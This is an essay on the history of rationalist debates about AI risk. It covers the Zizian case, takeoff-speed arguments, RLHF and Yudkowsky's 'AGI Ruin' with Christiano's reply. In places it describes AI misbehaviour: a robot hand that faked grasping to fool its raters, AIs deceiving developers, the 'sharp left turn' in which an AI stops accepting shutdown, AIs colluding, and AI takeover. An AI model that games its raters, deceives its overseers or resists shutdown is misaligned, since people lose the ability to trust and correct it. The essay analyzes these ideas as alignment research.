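The accused dispute much of this. The daughter had denied any role in her parents' deaths. Associated Press' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) reports that prosecutors have since charged her. In Vermont, investigators say the defendant drew a pistol and fired at Maland without warning. Her lawyer says agents had forced her and her companion out of their car, and that at least one agent also fired. Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026) reports the lawyer's complaint that the government had shared little of its evidence after 18 months.

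LaSota faces several criminal charges, but none of those reported is for killing anyone. In Maryland, she and two others face state charges over guns, LSD and trespassing, and a trial planned for early 2026 was postponed to June. Authorities have also accused her of obstructing the investigation in Pennsylvania. A separate federal charge of being an armed fugitive was still pending on November 12, 2026, when Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that LaSota would act as her own lawyer.

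Cathell (2026), in *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree*, writes that the group's one shared mission is to thwart the rise of AI. The deaths do little to support this. A landlord, an elderly couple and a border agent are unlikely targets for people trying to stop AI, and the alleged motive for killing Lind was to keep him from testifying about the earlier attack. Members do seem to hold radical views about AI, but also about veganism, animal rights and gender.

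Critics who think the movement produced the group have better evidence than this. Members met through rationalist and effective altruist circles, and some of their ideas are recognizably rationalist. One is timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's proposal that you should choose as if you were deciding for everyone who reasons as you do. It can favor never giving in to blackmail, because nobody gains by threatening a person who is known never to yield. LaSota's circle took this as a reason to resolutely resist anything they considered wrong. Another is "heroic responsibility", an idea from the Harry Potter novel that you remain responsible for the outcome even after you have done your duty. People who also believe the fate of the world is at stake may come to think ordinary rules no longer apply to them.

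The critics can also cite an early warning from Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, who tried to keep LaSota out of one of its programs because of LaSota's strange beliefs and behavior. A committee overruled Salamon, and CFAR stopped inviting LaSota only after more of its staff raised concerns.

The community replies that it shut LaSota out years before the first of these deaths, and that the group regarded CFAR and MIRI as enemies. Salamon has compared the group's beliefs to those of a doomsday cult. The man accused of killing Lind dictated a statement to reporters, addressed to Yudkowsky, describing himself as a former follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime." LaSota's more unusual doctrines, such as the claim that the two halves of a brain can have different genders and conflicting interests, do not come from the Sequences, which thousands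 of people have read without hurting anyone.

That last point shows that the ideas alone don't make people violent, but they could still have contributed. The argument about blackmail, for instance, justifies resistance only when the other side can predict it and will back down. A landlord suing for unpaid rent probably knows nothing of his tenants' decision theory, so their resolve can't deter him and may only make the conflict worse. The group seems to have taken a real rationalist idea and dropped the condition that made it sensible. The movement supplied the idea and the place where members met, but the group largely developed its isolation and hostility to outsiders itself.

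It is more accurate to call the Zizians a splinter group than current rationalists, because they had broken with the community's institutions before the deaths. The community can fairly say that they did not act for it, but they did come from it, and their bad reasoning doesn't prove otherwise.

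## Disagreements about AI risk before 2022

Yudkowsky never persuaded all rationalists of his views on AI. His first prominent opponent was Robin Hanson, who argued with him in late 2008 on the blog they both wrote for. Both expected intelligent machines to transform the economy, but Yudkowsky thought a single system might leap ahead of everyone else, while Hanson expected growth to be spread over many firms. Members of the community were still arguing about this in 2021, and the disagreement affected what they thought alignment researchers should do.

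### One leap or many small gains

Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate began on November 12, 2008, when Hanson asked readers to picture UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools are good for improving one another. The company sells little, keeps its best improvements to itself, and uses each generation of tools to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

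Hanson thought something like it had already been tried. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team invented the mouse and in 1968 demonstrated it, along with hypertext and video conferencing, to a thousand computer professionals. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

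Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far the winner of a technological race pulls ahead. The gap tends to be larger when each win makes the next one easier or when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when firms need one another's products, share standards, or can copy what leaks out. He thought leaks had become much more important over time. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but the gaps between winners and losers were much smaller in farming and industry.

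Hanson expected engineers to learn to copy human brains into software. Because software is easy to duplicate, enormous numbers of digital workers could soon follow, and the labor market would change very quickly.

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list but added a condition he called recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. The mouse may have made Engelbart's programmers faster, but not smarter. An AI that improved its own program could become a better programmer and then find improvements it had missed. Yudkowsky thought this kind of feedback explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson was not sure he understood the idea, and did not see why AIs would gain more from their early successes than human teams with tools.

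A simple series shows what depends on this. Suppose an AI project's first big improvement takes a year, and each later improvement of the same size takes *r* times as long as the one before. If *r* is less than 1, the time needed for all of them is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*) years.

With *r* = 0.5, the total is at most two years, however many improvements there are. With *r* = 0.9, the limit is ten years, which gives rivals much more time to catch up. If *r* is 1 or more, there is no runaway progress, because the added difficulty of finding each improvement cancels or outweighs the help from the last one. Physical limits would eventually end any real series of improvements, but with a low *r* one project could still advance a long way first.

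Yudkowsky also doubted that secrets would leak as freely as Hanson expected. He argued that Engelbart had little to lose by sharing the mouse with fellow scientists, but that AI projects with different values, each hoping to be the first to gain a decisive advantage, would have good reasons to share nothing.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had a very close precedent. Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about self-improving AI because people were the slowest part of his improvement loop, and they stayed about as clever as before. Human evolution is also a weak precedent, since no rival species could copy a partly evolved human brain. The two men debated the subject again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, and Hanson was still writing about it in 2014.

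### Should developers build tools or agents?

Holden Karnofsky approached AI risk as a charity evaluator. He was a founder of GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends where people should donate. In a conversation recorded by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn suggested research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. Tallinn admitted that the value of this work was hard to assess because nobody knew how long it would be before AI systems needed it. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his concern.

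Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, set out his objections to Yudkowsky's institute at length. The most discussed objection was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong post that reproduces this part, includes his example of Google Maps. The program plans routes far better than a person can, but it only displays the route, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would find the best route and then drive the car.

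Karnofsky thought developers could make a very intelligent AI that would calculate which action best served some purpose and explain its answer, leaving people to decide whether to act on it. He considered this much safer than giving an AI goals that its makers believed to be good and letting it act on its own, because a small mistake in those goals could be fatal.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft. He generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the institute had failed to answer clearly in writing. He put the complaint about tool AI in the second group.

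In his reply, Yudkowsky argued that Google Maps is safe partly because everyone knows what makes a route good. A superintelligent tool asked for a plan to cure cancer would have to search a vast number of plans and rank them by some standard. If that standard omitted something people care about, he argued, the top-ranked plan could be disastrous, and it might be too complicated for anyone to notice the danger. Asking for a summary wouldn't solve the problem, because the system would need to know which of the plan's many consequences matter to people before it could choose which to mention. Yudkowsky thought a tool AI was one design worth considering, but that making one safe would still require specialists in AI safety.

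His reply shows that a tool could be dangerous, but not that it would be as dangerous as an agent. People can often check an answer they could never have found, such as a mathematical proof, and a bad plan does less harm if someone has a chance to reject it. The more serious problem with Karnofsky's proposal turned out to be commercial. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the AI company's staff came to use its models. Early chatbots produced short pieces of code, which engineers copied into their text editors. Today's agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The chatbots were fairly close to what Karnofsky had wanted, but copying their answers by hand took time, so developers had a reason to let the AI act. Keeping AI as a tool would therefore require a way to stop people from turning it into an agent.

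### How deep learning divided alignment researchers

When Karnofsky wrote his critique, nobody knew what kind of program an advanced AI would be. Over the next few years, deep learning, which trains large networks of adjustable numbers, became the leading method in AI. Alignment researchers had to decide whether to study these networks or to work on a more basic theory of how a safe mind would reason.

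MIRI chose to work on theory, including the problem of how an AI that redesigns itself could trust its successor. Suppose an AI will build a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same rules of proof, the AI has to prove that its own rules never lead to a false conclusion. But the logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 showing that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The AI therefore can't give general approval to a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does, even if the successor is safe.

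Paul Christiano, who became the best-known advocate of the other approach, first worked on this one. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, a record of an October 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser says that Christiano was developing mathematics from a November 2012 MIRI workshop. The mathematics assigned probabilities to statements instead of treating them as simply true or false, so that a system could describe its own beliefs without running into a limit closely related to Löb's theorem.

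Christiano later argued that researchers should prepare for companies to build advanced AI with ordinary training methods. He called this "prosaic" alignment. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to describe in code but easy to recognize. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A second network learned to give each clip a score that predicted these choices:

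probability of choosing clip A over clip B = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*a* − *b*))),

where *a* and *b* are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance of choosing A, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The robot then practiced to get high scores. About 900 comparisons were enough, and the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, later became a standard part of training chatbots.

In the same project, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. This is a small example of what worried MIRI, because the training had rewarded whatever impressed the judges. The researchers fixed the problem by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to see. Christiano hoped people could keep making such corrections on more advanced systems, with other AIs helping them judge. MIRI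 expected that a system smart enough to be really dangerous would deceive the judges in ways they didn't notice.

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the main research program it had started in 2017 had largely failed. Christiano had been right about which systems alignment researchers would need to understand, but that does not make his methods sufficient for superintelligence, and he doesn't think they are. In November 2026 he gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

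### What "slow takeoff" means

Christiano's approach is more promising if takeoff is gradual and researchers can practice on weaker systems first. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes Nick Bostrom's definitions of takeoff speeds from his book *Superintelligence*: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These definitions leave it unclear when a takeoff begins and ends.

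In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed a test based on world output, the total value of what the world produces. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it doubles over a one-year period. The table shows the steady growth that each doubling time requires.

| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the recent pace) | 3% |
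| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Even in the slow version, world output would grow about six times as fast as it does now, and then faster still. Because this could happen within a decade, Bostrom might have classed it as moderate rather than slow.

Christiano argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any technology before the best one, because the worse version is easier to build. A slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would still be very valuable, so companies would use it. He thought AI good enough to make the economy grow by perhaps 50% a year would arrive years before AI good enough for 100%. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he therefore described the disagreement as mostly about the time before anyone builds a very powerful AI. He expected weaker systems to have radically transformed the world by then.

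He also had an answer to Yudkowsky's example of human brains. Evolution did not select for the ability to build a civilization, so a small change could produce a large benefit that had never been selected for. Companies are trying to build useful AI, so they should find most of the benefits along the way. This is a good reason to expect fewer jumps, but only if the companies know where to look. If the important ability depends on several parts that are worth little separately, it could still arrive suddenly despite heavy investment.

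Other members doubted that economic output was the right thing to measure. They argued that an AI could get into a position to take over well before its work showed up in economic statistics, so people waiting for growth to accelerate would notice the danger too late.

### The 2021 conversations and the search for a bet

In late 2021 MIRI published a long series of written conversations between Yudkowsky and other researchers that covers most of these disagreements. A survey of researchers the same year found a similarly wide spread of opinion.

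Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, mainly questioned whether alignment had to be as hard as Yudkowsky thought. Yudkowsky believed humanity would survive only if someone used a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and that any AI capable of this would itself be very dangerous. Ngo wondered whether an AI could do valuable scientific work, including work on alignment, without ambitious goals in the world. It might, for example, propose plans without wanting anyone to carry them out.

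This was close to Karnofsky's tool, and Yudkowsky objected to it for similar reasons. He thought the danger was in the search for plans that work despite obstacles, since the same ability lets a system work around the people supervising it. Ngo found this too abstract. He asked what Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence had correctly predicted in advance, and Yudkowsky struggled to explain why he was so confident in it. Ngo's demand was reasonable, because it is much easier to fit an explanation to past events than to predict new ones, and Yudkowsky was asking people to accept conclusions about minds that nobody had built.

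Yudkowsky and Christiano mainly debated takeoff. Christiano had written that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI would have a larger effect on the world sooner. Yudkowsky found this wording disingenuous, because people who expected a slow takeoff usually did not expect AI to transform the world any sooner after 2021. They only expected a longer period between the start of its effects and the arrival of superintelligence.

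Yudkowsky also predicted that weaker AI might barely affect economic growth, because much of the economy, such as housing and medicine, is tightly regulated. Output could therefore grow at its usual rate until an AI became powerful enough to ignore the rules. Christiano thought that people would find profitable uses for AI despite such barriers, and that progress usually follows fairly smooth trends when many people are investing in it.

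The two men wanted a bet that would separate these views, but they had trouble finding one. Yudkowsky's firmest prediction was that an AI well above the level of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann could improve itself explosively. If that prediction came true, there might be no one left alive to collect on a bet. He was less sure about AI at lower levels. He expected surprises before AI reached von Neumann's level but did not say where they would come, so years of steady progress would not refute him.

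Christiano and Yudkowsky were also closer than their arguments suggested. In a LessWrong discussion, Christiano gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff by his own definition, and 10% to 20% to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagined. When one person thinks a fast takeoff is likely and the other gives it a 30% chance, the result of a single bet provides little evidence about who is right.

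Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a forecast about mathematics on which they differed. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano had. With a ratio of two, Bayes' rule would raise Christiano's 30% probability of a fast takeoff to about 46%. Christiano had written in early 2022 that losing might move him to about 50%. Yudkowsky deserves some credit, but not much, because he had also thought the result unlikely. And AI can become good at mathematics sooner than expected without leaping ahead in everything else.

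During the conversations, Yudkowsky admitted that deep learning had surprised him by becoming more capable and more general much earlier than in the scenario he had defended against Hanson. The next year, in "AGI Ruin", he was publicly more pessimistic about AI risk.

### The takeoff dispute in 2026

By 2026 there was direct evidence on whether AI could speed up AI research. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data. They spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's staff estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They were confident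 that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

The speed is very uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the tests are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that progress sped up on several measures around 2024, but warned that it may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

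Yudkowsky's idea of recursivity has held up well. AI is now improving the process that produces AI, and by more than people who follow the subject closely expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Whether a doubling of speed leads to an explosion depends on whether each improvement in the series above keeps making the next one quicker to find. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If it doesn't compound, progress continues at about twice the old pace. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but the details of its bottleneck analysis are redacted. Skeptics such as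 Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, still doubt that self-improvement will lead to a fast takeoff.

Hanson was right that several companies would compete and that improvements would be hard to keep secret. Christiano now worries that powerful systems, or the techniques for building them, would leak or be stolen if a company tried to delay their release. But the leading companies have come to resemble UberTool in one respect. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that they have unreleased models stronger than their public ones, and they use AI heavily in their own research. Unlike UberTool, they also sell powerful models to the public, which helps rivals keep up. Hanson's digital copies of human brains have not appeared.

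Christiano's prediction about economic growth has fared worse so far. World output is still growing at a fairly ordinary rate, far below the 19% a year that a four-year doubling requires. This does not refute him yet, because growth could still accelerate before superintelligence arrives. But it would have to accelerate soon if superintelligence is close. After three more years of 3% growth, output would have to rise by 83% in the fourth year to complete a four-year doubling, and by then the economy would be close to doubling in a single year.

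Christiano told Patel there is perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing very little chance that the transition will look smooth. If superintelligence arrived that soon and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by the test Christiano proposed in 2018, and Yudkowsky's prediction that growth would stay ordinary until very late would have been more accurate than Christiano's.

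Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil gives about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Full automation in 2040 would still leave enough time for a slow takeoff, in which output first doubles over four years, provided that businesses find uses for AI as quickly as Christiano expected.

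## Yudkowsky's forecast of failure and the replies, 2022

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published the LessWrong post "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. He said people working on it should stop setting their hearts on survival and instead help humanity "die with slightly more dignity". He gave his reasons on June 5 in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 points, and Christiano replied at length two weeks later. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) still used the list as its baseline for measuring the field's progress.

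### Why "Death With Dignity" was not advice to give up

Yudkowsky gave "dignity" a technical meaning, the log odds of humanity's survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and every doubling of the odds adds one unit, or bit, of dignity:

dignity gained = log₂(odds after) − log₂(odds before).

The table shows what this means for the probability of survival.

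| Chance of survival at the start | After one doubling of the odds | After seven doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1% | 2% | 56% |
| 10% | 18% | 93% |
| 50% | 67% | 99% |

Yudkowsky's measure gives a project equal credit for doubling the odds of survival whether the chance starts at 0.1% or 50%, although it rises to only about 0.2% in the first case and to two in three in the second. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* describes this as a change of goal. Humanity either survives or doesn't, so people who care only about that result may see no point in work that will probably fail, but they can succeed a little at a time if their goal is to improve the odds.

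The bits also add up, and seven would raise a 1% chance of survival above 50%. Yudkowsky acknowledged that enough dignity would mean survival, but told readers not to get their hopes up.

He therefore advised people to keep working. When an imaginary questioner asks whether dignity means accepting death and not fighting a hopeless battle, he answers, "Don't be ridiculous." He admitted that he was trying a little less hard himself, having worn himself out when the chance of survival seemed closer to 50%. He wanted people to be ready for a "miracle", meaning some way he was wrong about AI that made the problem easier than he thought.

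Yudkowsky also warned people not to plan as if an unlikely hope were true just because everyone would die if it were false. He said people who do this rarely stop at one such assumption. After three, each with a 20% chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a 0.8% chance of being real. He also didn't want anyone to lie or commit crimes to save the world, because he thought such acts wouldn't work and would destroy the trust people would need if a real hope appeared.

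Because the post was dated April 1, readers were unsure how seriously to take it. At the end, the questioner asks whether it is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky replies "Why, of course!" and calls it a preview of what he might need to say if matters ever got that desperate. But he has just written that people who might panic should have an easy way to retreat, and he then tells the questioner to decide what to believe by working out what is true. His answer seems more like a way out for people who wanted one than a retraction.

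A colleague at MIRI later explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that only the title and the answer about the joke were unserious. MIRI had not made hopelessness its policy, and its staff did not all share Yudkowsky's estimate. In a survey the year before, five of its researchers gave probabilities of disaster ranging from 66% to 98%.

*Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the aim of raising the log odds but finds the slogan depressing. An "out", in card games, is a card that could still win the hand. The objection to the slogan is fair, because Yudkowsky recommended a state of mind for its effects. If talk of dying makes some people work less, it lowers the odds he wanted to raise.

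### The premises of "AGI Ruin"

"Death With Dignity" mostly assumed failure, and *AGI Ruin* tried to justify that assumption. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can handle about as wide a range of problems as people can. Yudkowsky set a low standard for success, saying he would be content with a powerful AGI that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

He also thought alignment was possible. He believed people could solve it if they had a hundred years and could try again after every failure, and that with a textbook from a century in the future, they could perhaps build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he forecast that they would not find the solutions in time.

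Yudkowsky called the list "poorly organized", but its main argument has five premises:

1. The first attempt to run a dangerously capable AI must succeed.
2. One careful group cannot keep everyone safe by abstaining.
3. Good behavior in training may not carry over to new conditions.
4. Training need not produce the goal that it rewards.
5. People cannot check plans that they do not understand.

Scientists usually solve hard problems by failing repeatedly. The organizers of a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College thought that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in AI in one summer, and later researchers learned from such disappointments. Developers can learn from weak AI systems in the same way, but Yudkowsky argued that the first failure of a dangerous one would be fatal. He concluded that researchers should already be as pessimistic as the veterans of other difficult fields,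 because they would not survive to learn that pessimism from their own failures.

Yudkowsky argued that a careful company could not prevent disaster by declining to build such a system, because the necessary chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He predicted that about two years after one group becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be too. He said building a weak, safe system wouldn't help either, because it would do nothing to stop the others. As in the 2021 conversations, he argued that the first group would have to use its AI to stop everyone else, which he called a "pivotal act". His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He did not recommend this, and meant it only to show roughly how much power the task would take.

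The premise about new conditions is that developers have to train an AI where its mistakes are survivable, and hope that its good behavior lasts once it is in use and has a real chance to overpower them.

A system might also behave well to deceive its developers. Yudkowsky asked when this problem would appear compared with the other problems of aligning a superintelligence. If it appears about halfway through them, around half of the problems will first appear after AI systems have begun to deceive their developers. Developers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to guess correctly what those problems were.

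Yudkowsky relied heavily on the comparison with human evolution to support the premise about goals. He added that people who rate an AI's answers make predictable mistakes, which the AI will learn to exploit. He also argued that looking inside the system might not solve the problem, because training it to avoid thoughts that a detector flagged as dangerous would partly train it to have dangerous thoughts that the detector missed.

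The last premise is that an AI useful for a pivotal act must know things that people don't, so the people supervising it can't foresee everything its plan would do. Yudkowsky compared this to showing an air conditioner's design to someone in the thirteenth century. That person could study all of it and still not see why the air comes out cold, because they wouldn't know the physics.

### Soares's "sharp left turn"

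One item on the list is that an AI's capabilities will generalize further than its alignment, meaning that its skills will keep working in unfamiliar situations where its good behavior fails. Soares based his own case mainly on this claim in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022).

Yudkowsky argues that contact with the world corrects an AI's bad reasoning but not its bad goals. An AI with false beliefs about physics will design machines that fail, whatever it wants the machines for, so many kinds of training push a system toward the same general skill of thinking accurately. That skill is compatible with any goal, so once the system has left the conditions of its training, nothing comparable pulls it back toward the goal its makers intended.

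Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in video games. The AI learns to pursue objectives that people describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from the game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities become general enough to master physics, biological engineering and psychology. Its skills transfer to the real world, but its willingness to be shut down does not, because staying on helps with almost any goal. Soares calls this moment a "sharp left turn". It doesn't require the AI to redesign itself, just as humans far surpassed chimpanzees without redesigning their own brains.

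This makes the claim hard to test. Soares expects AI systems to do well on many measures of alignment before the turn. He thinks such results are almost equally likely whether alignment is easy or hard, so they barely change his mind. He admits that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late, and calls this inconvenient. A better theory of intelligence could persuade him that he is wrong. So could AI systems that reached certain levels of ability without a sharp turn, although he could not specify those levels in advance.

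Soares did not think that alignment was extraordinarily difficult as a technical problem. He compared it to other scientific fields that people have mastered, but thought it was harder because people would have to master it before gaining much experience with AGI. He worried most that almost nobody was working on the central part, so his pessimism was partly a prediction about what researchers would choose to do. In a follow-up post, he went through existing research proposals to explain why he thought they neglected that part.

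### Christiano's reply

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), published on June 19, begins with a long list of agreements. Christiano thought powerful AI had a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He agreed that no current plan was very likely to work without a lot of revision, and that training an AI with a reward does not generally make it want the reward. He also agreed that people who see little hope should try to improve the log odds. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether researchers could make enough progress before the danger arrived.

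Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that developers must get alignment right the first time it really matters, but accused him of confusing this with the claim that they can learn nothing useful beforehand. He argued that researchers can produce small examples of alignment failures and try to understand how today's models work internally. He thought the greater difficulty was institutional, because companies can sell useful AI without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before developing more powerful systems.

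He also rejected Yudkowsky's argument about problems that stay hidden behind deception. He argued that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they lose anyway, and if they succeed, they can see the other problems and work on them. This is a good answer for problems that deception would conceal, but it doesn't cover those that arise only when an AI has a real opportunity to take over, since a weaker system, even an honest one, might give no sign of how it would later behave.

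Christiano thought developers could keep training AI systems as they became more intelligent in small steps, so good behavior would not have to survive one drastic change of conditions. But one of those steps still separates systems that cannot overpower people from systems that can. Gradual training is therefore more reassuring if behavior changes smoothly across that step and takeoff is slow enough for developers to pause and examine the systems.

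Christiano has since become less confident that takeoff will be slow. In the earlier discussion he gave a fast takeoff about a 30% chance. He now gives a slow one, by his own definition, only a 40% chance, according to a comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*. The commenter thinks Christiano's record of predictions is better than Yudkowsky's, but not by a huge margin.

Christiano considered animal breeding a better comparison than natural selection for thinking about an AI's goals, because developers can deliberately choose what to reward. He thought that if breeders had selected humans for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction, the result would quite likely be friendly people, at least up to current human levels of ability. He thought the program might keep working far beyond those levels if the smartest of the friendly humans ran it carefully. The comparison is useful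 because it includes a breeder who can notice mistakes, but breeders have never dealt with animals that understood the program and could pretend to be tame.

Christiano also expected AI to help with alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. An AI can be useful without solving the whole problem, by suggesting ideas, finding flaws in them and proposing changes. By the time AI could double the pace of AI research, he argued, it should also be able to greatly speed up work on alignment. He added that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete while still worse than people in many important ways, but he later retracted that claim.

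METR's 2026 assessment provides some evidence on the timing. It suggests that AI had brought Anthropic close to the doubling Christiano described while humanity was still alive to benefit. But METR measured how quickly the models' abilities improved, and Christiano's argument depends on alignment research keeping up. Faster AI research also leaves less time for that work.

Christiano pointed out that in almost every field of research, verifying a good idea is much easier than coming up with one. He also hoped that developers could train AI systems to find convincing flaws in one another's proposals. Yudkowsky expected sufficiently intelligent systems to make deals with each other instead. Christiano replied that the method need not depend on the systems' goals, because training can keep selecting those that raise the best objections. This works as long as people can recognize a good objection.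 It is more promising for a research result they can test repeatedly than for a plan they can try only once.

Christiano agreed that persuading the whole world not to build powerful AI would be very difficult, but he rejected the idea of a pivotal act. He argued that a company able to disable everyone else's chips could also impose its own world order, and that governments would treat it as a threat to their existence. He thought ordinary political action was more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky thought humanity was to survive by any means. He added that well-behaved AI systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as by convincingly demonstrating that misaligned AI was a threat.

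*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), which collected the views of eight team members, also records ethical objections to the framing of pivotal acts. Christiano's alternative removes the need for a single overwhelming act, but somebody still has to stop or outpace the least careful developer.

### Which premises carry the near-certainty

Overall, Christiano thought Yudkowsky raised many good points but "makes confident assertions that are much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". He gave the example of MIRI's failure to find a formula for an AI that would let people shut it down, which Yudkowsky cited as a reason to think such an AI is unworkable. Christiano replied that few people had tried, and that MIRI would also fail at most problems that established fields solve routinely.

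He made a similar point about research in general. To show that a line of research is hopeless, a critic has to show that every version future researchers might try would fail. Yudkowsky often gave good reasons why a particular proposal would not work as it stood, but those reasons support a much weaker conclusion.

Most of the five premises support serious concern but not near-certainty. Good behavior *may* not carry over, and training *need* not produce the intended goal. The premises about the first attempt and about checking plans explain why a mistake would be hard to catch or correct. Together, the premises show that developers have no guarantee of safety and could lose everything if they are wrong. Christiano accepted much of this.

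To get from there to a forecast of almost certain failure, "may not" has to become "will not". Soares's claim about generalization does most of that work, and the evidence for it is thin. Yudkowsky himself describes human evolution as the "one data point" in which an outside process of selection produced general intelligence. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much one case can show. Someone who starts with no idea how often such a process fails, and then sees it fail *k* times in *n* trials, should give the next failure a probability of

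(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

With one failure in one trial, the estimated chance of another failure is two in three. This is alarming, but it leaves failure far from certain. The estimate also treats evolution as if it were just like AI training, a comparison Christiano disputes.

The rest of the confidence must come from Soares's theoretical argument that nothing pulls a capable system back toward the intended goal. That argument has some force, but it doesn't settle how close to the goal training can bring a system, or whether people can keep correcting it. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review with a mostly pessimistic conclusion, also considers the opposite claim, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own and how much people will supervise them.

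Near-certainty of failure also depends on the premise that abstaining from building advanced AI is useless. Yudkowsky says people could solve alignment if they had enough time and could survive their failures. An effective worldwide halt would give them more time, so he has to be confident that no such halt will happen. In 2022 he treated this as close to settled, but his 2025 book with Soares argues for a halt.

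The two sides also disagreed about how to combine the probabilities. Christiano thought there were several separate ways for things to go well. If, for example, lessons from weaker systems, help from AI and government action each had an independent 20% chance of being enough, the chance that all three would fail would be 0.8³, or about 51%. Being 95% sure that they would all fail would require giving each less than a 2% chance. Soares thought success required clearing many technical, political and moral hurdles. With four hurdles and an even chance of clearing each, the chance of success would be only about 6%.

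Neither calculation is realistic, because the chances are not independent. If alignment is much harder than researchers think, lessons from weaker systems and help from AI could both fail for the same reason. That makes the chance that all three will fail higher than 51%. But if any one of them has a 20% chance of being enough, the chance of failure cannot exceed 80%. To justify near-certainty, Yudkowsky needed strong reasons to dismiss each of them. His reasons for doubting that any existing plan would work were stronger than his reasons for thinking that nobody would find a better one.

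## Arguments within the community that doom is unlikely

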